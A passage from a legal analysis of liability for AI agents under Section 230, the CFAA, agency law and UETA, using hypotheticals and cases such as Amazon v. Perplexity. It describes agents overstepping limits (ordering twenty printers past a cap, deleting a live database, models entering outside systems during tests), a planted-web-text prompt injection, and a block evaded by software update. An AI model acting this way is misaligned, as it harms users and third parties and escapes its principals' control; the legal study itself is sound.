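*Perkins* helps the supplier, though the court decided only that the lawsuit could continue. LinkedIn sent standard wording, whereas an agent's model composes each email afresh. This makes the company's authorship less obvious but does not make anyone else the author. A more important difference is that LinkedIn's users allegedly did not know about the reminders. If the user in case C had read the draft and clicked "send", the provider could distinguish *Perkins*, because Koh stressed that LinkedIn's users could not edit the reminders. The user would then share responsibility for the libel, but the provider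 would still lose its immunity because the model wrote the email.

The lawsuits over Grok may produce a more recent precedent. The class action that Hendrix describes concerns images that xAI's chatbot itself posted publicly, so the chatbot resembles an agent that writes and sends a message. In September 2026 a California judge refused to pause a class action over Grok's deepfakes or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Three teenagers from Tennessee have brought a separate suit. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, thinks it could test how far Section 230 reaches.

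| Case | Alleged duty | Source of the harmful information | Would Section 230 defeat the claim? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: twenty printers | Follow the user's instructions and limit | The agent's model | No | Very high |
| B: deleted database | Protect the live data | The agent's model | No | High |
| C: false emails, if the model invented the claim | Not to spread a damaging falsehood | The agent's model | Probably not | Fairly high |

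### When the user writes the email

The answer in case C reverses if the user types the false sentence and tells the agent to send exactly those words to 300 contacts. The provider is then carrying someone else's message, much as an email company does. Section 230 would very probably defeat the supplier's claim against the provider, even if the supplier had warned the provider beforehand. The supplier could still sue the user, who has no immunity for his own words.

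*Doe v. City of Warwick* (2025) casts some doubt on this. Somebody used a service called Tip411 to send the police false anonymous tips about the plaintiff, and officers confronted him aggressively. A federal court in Rhode Island let him sue the company behind the service over a defective product, partly because the company did not review or edit the tips and so, the court reasoned, was not acting as a publisher. Goldman rightly calls this "clearly wrong", because the statute's definition of a protected service expressly includes companies that provide internet access, and they pass on nearly everything unread. Under the court's reasoning, an agent provider would lose its immunity by delivering the user's words unchanged.

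Correcting the user's spelling would not change the result, and choosing the recipients probably wouldn't either. Suppose the user said "send this to everyone who buys from them", and the agent picked out the 300 contacts. The supplier could cite *Perkins*, where Koh counted LinkedIn's control over the number of reminders against the company. But repetition was part of the harm in that case, because people who keep getting reminders may become annoyed with the person named in them. A libel does its damage through its content, and although sending it to more people makes the damage worse, Section 230 protects the distribution of other people's statements.

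Most users, however, write something like "let our contacts know this supplier may be in trouble" and leave the wording to the agent. If the agent changes "may be in trouble" to "is insolvent", it has done much the same thing as the editor in *Roommates.com* who deletes the word "not".

The supplier would then have to prove where the stronger wording came from. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose using the agent's design as evidence. Courts would treat the system's goals as a stand-in for the intent that the law normally looks for in a person, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safeguards as a stand-in for reasonable care. Mukherjee and Chang want to trace the system's conduct back to the people who designed, deployed or used it, without blaming the machine or making it a legal person.

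One argument about Section 230 is that if a developer gives an AI system goals that encourage or facilitate illegal content, those goals can be evidence that the developer materially contributed to the illegality, which would forfeit its immunity. For example, if a provider trained a sales agent to get as many replies as possible, and the training records showed that alarming emails scored best, those records could support the argument that the alarming wording came from the product and not from the user.

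Such evidence would be useful in a case of mixed authorship, but it has limits, because a company can create a falsehood without wanting to. An agent whose only goal is to write clear, polite emails may still make up a claim of insolvency, and its harmless goal would not mean that someone else created the claim.

Mukherjee and Chang also apply the idea to Section 230 only for illegal content, and they acknowledge that the statute's application to generative AI is contested. They discuss a physical act, the 2023 San Francisco crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and treat it as a matter of defective design and corporate negligence. Cases A and B are closer to that crash than to a dispute over content. Evidence about the agent's goals and safeguards might help the plaintiffs in those cases prove carelessness, but they would not need it to defeat immunity.

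### False listings and planted instructions

In another version of case A, the agent buys one printer within the budget, but the seller has described a broken machine as new. The loss now starts with a third party's false statement. A legal expert told Fortune (2025) that immunity often survives when AI only extracts quotes or snippets, as a search engine does. If the agent showed the user the seller's description and the user decided to buy, Section 230 would probably bar a claim that the provider had misled him, because that claim would treat the provider as the publisher of the seller's words.

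The user has a better claim if the agent made the purchase without asking. He can argue that the agent should have checked the seller's record or chosen a shop that accepts returns. The provider would reply that either step requires examining third-party listings, and that under *Calise* a duty to monitor third-party content is a publisher's duty.

That reply is somewhat persuasive, but *Calise* concerned monitoring content that a company publishes, while the agent reads the listing as a buyer. A personal shopper who believes a false label may have been careless, but he is not the label's publisher. The provider could also have prevented the loss by declining to buy, without changing the listing. The New Orleans court reasoned similarly about Airbnb's bookings. Section 230 would probably not bar this claim, though this is less certain than in the original case.

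The pending casino-app appeal could make it even less certain. In its brief, Meta describes the virtual chips as part of the third-party games it hosts, which would turn a claim over payments into a claim over hosting. If the Ninth Circuit accepts that, agent providers could argue that a purchase made through a false listing cannot be separated from the listing either. They would still have to explain how an agent hosts content when it only shops on other companies' sites.

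The third party may also be an attacker who plants text on a web page, which an agent then mistakes for an instruction. Suppose that text causes the agent to send the false emails in case C. If the attacker wrote the sentence about insolvency and the agent copied it word for word, the provider can plausibly argue that the libel came from another content provider. The supplier could in theory sue the attacker, if anyone can find him.

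The supplier might instead sue the provider for negligence, for letting a stranger's web page take control of a customer's email account. Whether Section 230 bars this claim may depend on which precaution the supplier says was missing. Screening every web page for malicious text sounds like monitoring third-party content, but requiring the user's approval before any mass email does not, because the provider could do that without looking at what the pages or emails said. Even then, the result could easily go either way, because the supplier was harmed only by what the emails said, and under the Massachusetts test a claim that rests on a message's content treats the defendant as the message's publisher.

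If the planted text makes the agent wipe a database, the claim is much stronger, because the harm does not depend on anyone reading anything. The attacker's text helped cause the loss, but the Ninth Circuit held in *Internet Brands* that this kind of causation is not enough for immunity. The answer in Case B is therefore probably the same even though the attacker is also a wrongdoer.

### Platforms that host other companies' agents

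A company might run only an online store where other developers offer their agents. If one of those agents deletes a customer's database, the customer could claim that the company should have removed the agent from the store. Courts would probably treat the store like an app store and hold the company immune.

In September 2026 a California federal judge dismissed a proposed class action against Google over "pig butchering" apps, which scammers use to draw people into fake cryptocurrency investments. According to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*, the plaintiffs alleged that Google had falsely advertised its Play Store as safe. The judge held that Section 230 barred the claims but allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

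A platform does not necessarily lose immunity by supervising sellers and taking a share of their revenue. In *Gibralter v. DMS Flowers* (2025), a federal court considered state-law trademark claims against Teleflora, whose platform hosts online shops for florists. The court held that Teleflora was immune because the complaint showed at most that it controlled, monitored and profited from the offending content, not that it had helped create it.

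Working closely with the developer is riskier. EZ Lynk, which distributed software that defeats emissions controls, allegedly began working with one of the software's makers about two years before launching its own system, and ran a Facebook group with that maker to help drivers install the software. The Second Circuit held that these facts, if true, meant EZ Lynk was not a neutral intermediary. Goldman objects that the ruling could endanger every app store, since they all give developers technical specifications and review their work. His concern applies to stores for agents too, but a store that publishes the same specifications for everyone differs considerably from one that helps a particular maker with a product the store knows is illegal.

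A platform that also supplies the AI model has a weaker case for immunity. An outside developer may have written the agent's instructions and chosen its tools, but the platform's own model generates the command that does the damage. The platform could therefore be immune from a claim over the developer's work, which it only hosts, but not from a claim over the command.

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, describes this change of role more generally in *When Intermediaries Become Participants*. He argues that Congress wrote Section 230 for services that hosted other people's speech, while AI systems increasingly produce answers, draft documents and carry out tasks. He does not call the law obsolete, but he says lawmakers and courts must first decide what kind of thing an AI system is. If it is an intermediary, the law will focus on moderation and speech; if it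 is a product, on testing and defects; and if it supports institutions' decisions, on audits and explanations. A system that acts autonomously may need entirely new rules.

Sidney is right that an agent often takes part in events, whereas a message board would only have carried posts about them. But courts apply the Section 230 test to each claim, so they do not have to classify a whole system before deciding a case. The same email agent can be an intermediary when it sends a message its user dictated and the author of a libel when it drafts the message itself.

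*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) raises a similar question of classification, calling it unclear whether agents that synthesize content are platforms, which may be immune, or publishers, which may be liable. But the statute protects publishers of other people's material, so it does not divide companies into immune platforms and liable publishers.

### Agents that block or filter

Subsection (c)(2) is relevant to agents that keep material away from their users, for example by screening email or clearing a social media feed. Its paragraph (B) protects companies that supply the technical means to restrict access and, unlike paragraph (A), does not mention good faith. In *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009), the Ninth Circuit applied paragraph (B) to security software that had blocked another company's programs.

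Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to find out whether paragraph (B) also covers tools that act inside a user's account. He wanted to release Unfollow Everything 2.0, a browser extension that would unfollow all of a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages, which would in effect turn off the newsfeed. Meta had threatened to sue the British developer of an earlier version. According to the Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the institute sued on his behalf on 1 May 2024, asking a federal court to declare that Section 230 would protect him or, if it would not, that the tool broke neither Meta's terms of service nor the computer crime laws.

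Three civil liberties groups supported him in EFF's *Amici Brief in Support of Plaintiff Ethan Zuckerman* (2024), arguing that Congress meant to protect technology that gives users control over what they see. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the case in November 2024 without deciding that question. The Knight Institute said she believed Zuckerman needed to write the program first. She left him free to sue again, but the institute now lists the case as concluded.

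Unfollow Everything would have been a simple agent, since it would have carried out a series of actions on someone else's website for its user. If paragraph (B) covers it, the provider of a filtering agent has a defence against a platform that objects to the filtering. The provider would probably also be immune if a business complained that the agent had blocked its emails. However, the Ninth Circuit held in *Enigma v. Malwarebytes* (2019) that (c)(2) does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons.

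The user's own claim is harder to predict. Suppose the agent mistakes an important invoice for spam and hides it, and the user has to pay a penalty. Subsection (c)(2) applies to material that the provider or user "considers" objectionable, and the user did not object to the invoice. The provider could argue that the software's classification expressed the provider's own view of the email, but it would then be treating a mistake as an opinion.

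Section 230(c)(2) covers only the restriction of access. If an agent blocks a sender and then emails the sender's customers to accuse him of fraud, the provider needs a different defence for the email.

### The best argument for immunity

A lawyer defending an agent provider could combine several precedents into a fairly strong argument. The user decides what the agent should do, and other people's websites and files supply most of the facts. The agent converts this material into a form that another machine accepts, as the search engines in *Marshall's Locksmith* converted vague locations into map pins. Section 230 expressly mentions software that chooses, analyzes and translates content. Any duty to prevent harmful commands would force the provider to check what users type and what websites contain, and under *Calise* the law cannot require that kind of monitoring.

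Section 230 could still bar a claim that the agent was badly designed. In *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, Rohingya plaintiffs alleged that Meta had designed Facebook to encourage hateful posts, and the Ninth Circuit still held that Section 230 barred their claims. The provider's lawyer could also argue that a company whose agents carry out millions of tasks cannot review them all, just as AOL could not review every posting.

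This argument works for an agent that passes on other people's words. It fails in cases A and B because other people did not supply the harmful part. Nobody had asked for twenty printers or told the coding agent to delete the live database. In *Marshall's Locksmith*, by contrast, the map pins reproduced the scammers' own false claim. In *Doe 1*, people wrote the posts, and the plaintiffs' injuries depended on what those posts said.

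The comparison with translation is also weaker for agents than for chatbots. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes how an agent sets its own intermediate goals, selects tools, evaluates the results and tries again. Each of these steps makes the final command depend less on the user's instruction and more on the provider's system.

A provider that monitors its agent by checking commands before they run is inspecting its own product's output, not material supplied by third parties. It can often do this with rules that don't depend on content, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting live data.

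Plaintiffs might not need to rely on the distinction between content and design that matters in social media cases. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) treats that distinction as one of the main routes to holding AI companies accountable, citing Judge Kuhl's ruling that Section 230 protects a platform's decisions about publication but not design choices such as beauty filters. The distinction is hard to apply to a social media feed because the design and the posts reach the user together, but in case A there is no harmful post to separate from the design.

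The point about volume is more persuasive for messages than for purchases or deletions. Wilkinson feared in *Zeran* that a service facing liability would suppress lawful speech. A provider worried about libel may stop its agent from drafting any warning about a supplier, including true ones. If the worry is unwanted purchases, the provider will ask users to confirm more orders, which is inconvenient but doesn't suppress speech.

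## Who performed the act: the user, the company or the program

A provider without immunity can still defeat some claims by showing that somebody else performed the act. Federal computer crime law applies to whoever enters a computer without permission, copyright law makes whoever copies a work directly liable, and a purchase binds whoever made it. If the user performed the act, the provider may not be liable, even though its software carried out every step.

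The argument works less well against claims for negligence or defective products. A carpenter who cuts his hand on a power saw was the one using it, but he can still sue the manufacturer if the blade guard was badly designed. In case A, a ruling that the user bought the twenty printers might let the shop keep his money. Statutes on electronic contracts also address that question. The ruling would not settle whether the provider owes him compensation for an agent that exceeded his limit.

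### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit's ruling of 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading decision on who performs an AI agent's actions. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the user's browser sends the resulting requests to Amazon. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court gave great weight to the fact that Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

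Amazon wanted agents to identify themselves. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had disguised Comet as Google Chrome and refused to follow Amazon's rules for agents. Amazon had already blocked the Assistant once, and Perplexity had got around the block with a software update, according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

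On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial. She reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well as the shopper's. She barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

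On appeal, Perplexity compared the Assistant to a browser that fills in a shopper's address and card number at checkout. Amazon replied that an ordinary browser feature is passive, whereas Perplexity's servers sent the Assistant instructions for moving around the store. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then goes in, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

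The three judges sided with Perplexity. Judge Milan Smith first reasoned that the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, which must mean a person, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". He then relied on *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court described access as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Perplexity had received screenshots and sent instructions, but the user's browser had communicated with Amazon, so he concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the Assistant's help.

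The first step shows only that the Assistant did not break the law. A company can also be a "whoever", since the statutory definition that Smith cited expressly includes corporations. The decision favored Perplexity because of the route the messages took. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) reads the decision the same way and warns that the result might differ for an agent that contacts another company's servers directly. That gives developers a reason to move software onto users' machines.

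Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping, and he doubted that Congress meant to criminalise shopping with an agent. This is a good reason to read the CFAA narrowly, but it has little bearing on an ordinary lawsuit for damages.

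Smith's treatment of California law is less convincing. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), the state law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else's computer "to be accessed". A company whose servers work out each step of a visit arguably causes that access. Smith replied only that the law still focuses on the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

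The court expressly left open whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort claims, which include negligence and libel. It also did not decide whether a company with more control over its agent might itself access a website. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) adds that the court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. An agent provider could not safely cite the decision as a defence in case B or case C.

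### From computer crime to terms of service

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that the judges should have deferred to Chesney's factual findings and that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents, according to MLex (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon as now relying on contract law instead of hacking law. The accusation could still affect the CFAA claim, because if Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's directly, the main factual basis for the August ruling would no longer hold.

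Amazon had meanwhile started blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency after asking Meta to remove it from the assistant. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store saw a message that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". The Ninth Circuit had noted that Amazon could still regulate access this way, through its terms for users.

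The message shows that when the law treats the user as the one who acted, the rules that the provider escapes may apply to the user, who has less money and probably has not read them. Goldman asked, in comments on McCarthy's (2026) post *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, whether Amazon could now bring computer crime or other claims against Perplexity's users. Amazon has an obvious commercial reason not to sue its own shoppers, but an outsider harmed by an agent, such as the supplier in case C, would have no such reason.

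### Safe deposit boxes, video recorders and concert tickets

Ten years earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled against a company that acted with its users' permission. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Power Ventures ran a website that let people manage several social networks in one place. It offered $100 each to the first hundred people who brought in a hundred new friends. When users agreed to take part, Power's software sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop and blocked its IP address, but Power switched to other addresses and continued.

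The court held that Power violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after receiving the company's letter, even though users had let Power into their accounts. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) reads the decision as allowing a platform to revoke a third party's access regardless of what users want. The judges compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to fetch jewellery from a safe deposit box but arrives at the bank carrying a shotgun. The bank can throw him out even though the friend still wants him to have the jewellery.

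Chesney had followed *Power Ventures* in her ruling against Perplexity. Smith distinguished that case because the earlier court had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had focused on whether Power had permission. This is a fair reading, but it means that the Ninth Circuit had never properly considered who performs the access until it heard a case about an AI agent.

Another part of *Power Ventures* may matter more for case C. Facebook also sued under the federal law on commercial email, arguing that messages about the promotion misleadingly named Facebook as the sender. The court disagreed because more than one person can initiate a message, and Power, its users and Facebook had all initiated these. Libel law also allows a statement to have several publishers. So even if the provider in case C proves that the user sent the emails, a court could still find that the provider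 sent them too.

Courts face a similar question in copyright cases when they decide who made a copy. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the cable company Cablevision offered customers a video recorder that stored their programmes on Cablevision's servers instead of in a box at home. Television and film companies sued Cablevision for making unlicensed copies. The Second Circuit held that the customer made each recording by choosing the programme and pressing the button, just as the owner of a home video recorder does.

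*Cartoon Network* is hard to reconcile with the importance of location in *Perplexity*. Cablevision owned the servers, ran the software and kept the recordings, but the court held that the customer made the copies. By that reasoning, a shopper who asks an agent to buy a particular printer is the buyer, wherever the agent runs.

But the Second Circuit also distinguished between asking a human employee to make a copy and giving a command to a system that "automatically obeys". Agents fit neither category exactly. Ordering one named product at a fixed price is close to pressing a button. Asking for "a good printer for the office" leaves most of the decision to the agent, much as a customer might leave it to a shop assistant. If the agent orders twenty printers, it has not obeyed the request. The ruling is also narrower than providers might like, because the plaintiffs chose not to argue that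 Cablevision was liable for helping its customers to copy.

Goldman also compares *Perplexity* with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). RMG supplied software that brokers used to buy tickets to popular concerts before ordinary fans could. Ticketmaster won a preliminary injunction against RMG on several grounds, including copyright and breach of its terms of use. As Goldman understands the rather unclear facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for instance by relaying their purchase requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block.

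RMG's customers wanted the tickets and started the purchases, much as Comet's users do. Goldman asks whether the *Perplexity* reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether *RMG* suggests that Amazon should win on some other legal theory. He thinks courts may end up examining what a software provider does for its users and treating the provider as the actor once it does too much, though nobody can currently say how much that is. That approach would put many agent providers at risk, because their servers may choose every step.

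### Whose errand was the agent running?

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes a test based on whose task the agent was carrying out, regardless of where the software runs. If the task was the user's, courts would presume that the provider shares the user's right to enter the website. The website's operator could overcome the presumption by showing that the provider had used the visit for its own purposes, such as a commercial project the user had not asked for.

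Wu takes the idea from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An agent in this sense has authority to do what the principal asks and whatever is necessary or incidental to it. An employee who leaves his delivery route to visit a friend is on what the law calls a "frolic", and his employer is generally not liable for harm he causes during it.

The test explains some earlier decisions quite well. Power's invitations promoted Power, so Facebook could have argued that the company was acting for itself. In *Oracle v. Rimini Street* (2018), which Wu discusses, Rimini, a support company, used automated tools to download Oracle's materials for customers who were licensed to have them. Oracle's terms prohibited the method, but the Ninth Circuit held that Rimini had not violated California's computer crime law, because the taking itself was permitted.

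Hosted agents, which run on the provider's servers, show the main advantage of Wu's approach. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, for example, uses its own virtual computer instead of the customer's. Suppose two shoppers order the same printer from the same website, one through an agent in her browser and the other through a hosted agent. Under the reasoning in *Perplexity*, the hosted agent's provider might have accessed the website unlawfully while the other provider had not. Under Wu's test, each agent was running its shopper's errand, so each provider inherits that shopper's permission. Wu's result is more sensible, since neither the shoppers nor the shop would notice much difference between the two agents.

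The test works less well when the agent makes a mistake. If the user asks for one printer and the hosted agent orders twenty, the agent has exceeded the user's instructions without serving any purpose of the provider's. Wu's presumption applies to an agent that follows directions, and his exception applies to a provider that pursues its own objectives, so neither covers this case. Treating the agent's act as the user's anyway makes sense for entry to a website, but it would be harsh to make the user pay for nineteen unwanted printers on that basis.

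An agent's action can also serve both the user and the provider. An agent might buy the printer the user wanted from a shop that pays the provider a commission, or keep a record of the visit to improve the provider's products. Wu would not extend the user's permission to independent projects like these, but a website's operator would often have to sue to find out about them.

Courts applying California's wiretapping law already disagree about a similar question, which is whether a company that records a conversation for one of the parties counts as an extension of that party. Some courts say it does unless it uses the recording for its own purposes. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court instead asked whether the company was capable of using it that way. Under that stricter test, most agent providers would count as separate from their users, because they could use what their agents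 see for their own purposes.

Wu's argument concerns the CFAA, and he would leave most other disputes to contract and tort law. Turning his presumption into a general defence would be a mistake, because even ordinary agency law doesn't excuse an agent who harms a third person while acting for someone else. A courier who carelessly injures a pedestrian is liable, and his employer usually is too.

### Companies that blame their software

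Courts have been much less willing to treat someone or something else as the actor when a company uses software to deal with the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. But Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay him the difference.

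Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer, Moffatt. A small claims tribunal in British Columbia took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had been careless about the chatbot's accuracy. It ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812 in damages, interest and fees.

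The tribunal's decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada had deployed the chatbot to speak to customers on its behalf, and Moffatt had not directed it to do anything, so the airline could not sensibly say that he had given himself the wrong information. A provider has a better argument that the user was in charge when the agent works for the person it harms, as in case A.

*Mobley v. Workday* (2024) went further, because the defendant was the software's supplier. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that the tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

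In Mobley v. Workday, Workday argued that it was not the employer and only supplied software. Judge Rita Lin let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under the discrimination laws, because they had allegedly delegated to it their traditional role of rejecting candidates. She reasoned that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could gut those laws. She did not decide whether Workday had discriminated, which Mobley still had to prove.

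Under Lin's reasoning in *Mobley*, acting on someone else's behalf can count against a provider. Workday's work on the employers' behalf brought it into the case, whereas in *Perplexity* the agent's work on someone else's behalf helped keep the company out. The statutes explain part of the difference, since the discrimination laws expressly mention an employer's agents and the CFAA has no comparable provision. Workday's tools also allegedly made a decision that the law regulates, whereas Smith thought of the Assistant as helping the user carry out her own decision.

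Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a lawsuit on the ground that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The provider in case B therefore could not defeat a California claim by arguing that the coding agent deleted the database autonomously.

AB 316 bars defendants from blaming the program, but it does not settle whether the company or the user is responsible. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault. The provider in case B could therefore say that the firm had carelessly given the agent access to its live database. The provider could also have made Perplexity's argument under AB 316, because Perplexity said that its users had acted, not that the Assistant had acted alone.

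### Programs as instruments

Agency law offers providers little support for treating an AI agent as a separate actor. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot be an agent in the legal sense because it cannot hold rights or owe duties. If it malfunctions in a way that nobody expected, its user is in the same legal position as if any other equipment had malfunctioned.

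The tribunal in Moffatt reached much the same conclusion without relying on the Restatement. But the rule doesn't settle who "uses" an AI agent. The shopper uses the Assistant to buy a printer, and Perplexity uses it to provide a service. A provider looks even more like a user when the agent is on its servers, because it runs the program every time a customer sends a request. The rule was easier to apply to a business that bought software and ran it on its own computers.

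Noam Kolt, a law professor, makes more use of agency law in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), but to identify problems, not to prove that AI agents are legal agents. People who delegate work face the risk that the agent knows more than they do, has wide discretion, or serves some other interest. Delegating to an AI system also carries these risks, and agency law has developed responses to them over centuries.

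Kolt doubts that the traditional ways of controlling human agents, by rewarding, monitoring and punishing them, will work well enough for AI agents. A principal can't reward or punish software through its pay, its decisions may be hard to interpret, and it can act faster and on a larger scale than anyone can supervise. He therefore argues for new technical and legal arrangements that would make agents' activities more visible and assign liability for them.

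His criticism also weakens the case for always treating the user as the actor. The law holds employers responsible for their employees partly because employers can select, train and supervise them. A person who rents an AI agent can give it instructions and perhaps set a spending limit, but only the provider can retrain the model or redesign the checks on its commands. If a court treated the agent as merely the user's instrument, the loss would fall on the user, who is less able than the provider to prevent similar losses.

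The user sometimes has more control than the provider. When a firm gives a coding agent full access to its live database despite the provider's warning, it makes a decision that the provider could not make for it.

### When no customer gave the order

In July 2026, AI models made by OpenAI and Anthropic entered other companies' systems during tests. No customer had told them to, so these incidents are harder than any of the cases above.

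The reasoning in *Perplexity* does not fit them well, because there was no shopper whose browser could count as the visitor. The closest equivalent to a user is whoever ran the test. But the CFAA requires intentional access, and a tester who expected the model to stay within the test did not intend it to enter a stranger's computer. If the model is only a tool, it has no intent of its own that could meet the requirement. Judge John Hinderaker raised this difficulty when he asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" at the *Perplexity* hearing.

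Wu's test also leads to an awkward result. The model was carrying out the tester's task, so there was no customer whose permission anyone could inherit. But entering an unrelated company's system was presumably not part of that task. If a human employee had done it, a court might call it a frolic and hold the employee liable instead of the employer. Treating the model the same way would leave the injured company with nobody to sue.

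The Restatement avoids that result by treating the program as an instrument, which can't go on a frolic. An unexpected act by a program is a malfunction, and courts then look to the people responsible for the program. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two law professors whom Wu cites, reach a similar position for a different reason. They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should judge the people and companies that use them by objective standards of conduct.

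To prove negligence, the owner of the computer system would have to show that whoever ran the test, or built the model, failed to take reasonable care and caused a loss the law recognizes. The owner would not have to show that anyone intended the model to get into the system. In a California case, AB 316 would bar either defendant from arguing in defense that the model acted on its own.

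## What liability remains without immunity

Section 230 would probably not protect the provider in cases A and B, or in case C if the model invented the insolvency. The plaintiffs would still have to win under contract, negligence or libel law. The firm and its customers in case B lost the most money but may recover the smallest share of their losses.

### The buyer and the shop

The buyer in case A first needs to know whether he owes the shop for twenty printers. The main statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It applies to "electronic agents", programs that people use to start or answer transactions without reviewing each step. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says this definition could include AI shopping agents.

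The Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did. Section 9 attributes an electronic order to a person if it was that person's act, and the Act's official comments treat a program as the tool of whoever uses it. They give the example of a computer programmed by its owner to order goods when stock reaches a certain level.

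That computer does what its owner told it to do, whereas the agent in case A ignored a limit. UETA doesn't assign that risk to either side. Agency law might, since it binds people to acts within the authority they gave or appeared to give, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) noted that courts had not yet applied it to autonomous AI systems. The shop has a good argument either way, because the order came through the buyer's account with his card and the shop could not have known about his $200 limit.

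Section 10 lets an individual avoid a transaction if he made an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave him no chance to prevent or correct it. He must report the error promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. Someone who types 20 instead of 2 on a shop's automated order page could use this rule if the page had no confirmation step.

The rule covers errors "made by the individual", and under the official comments an error by the electronic agent itself falls under other rules. In case A the agent made the error, not the buyer, and the shop's system handled the order correctly, so the rule does not apply. Some commentators read the rule more broadly than its text supports. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) describes it as letting customers reverse a purchase whenever their shopping agent gave them no way to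 correct a mistake, and the Future of Privacy Forum takes a similar view.

The comments discuss a similar case, in which a buyer orders 100 widgets and his own system changes the figure to 1,000. If the two sides had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the change, and only one of them used it, that side can avoid the order. Otherwise the ordinary law of mistake applies, and one side's mistake usually undoes a contract only if the other side had reason to know of it or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. Stanford Law School gives the example of an agent that books a hotel in France but leaves a note about a conference in Paris, Texas, which is a clue to the mistake. An order for twenty printers contains no such clue, because offices routinely buy that many.

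### What the card rules add

Federal law caps a consumer's liability for unauthorized charges at $50 for credit cards and, for debit cards, usually at $50 or $500 depending on how quickly the consumer reports them. But a credit card charge is authorized, and so falls outside the cap, if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says this definition arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions.

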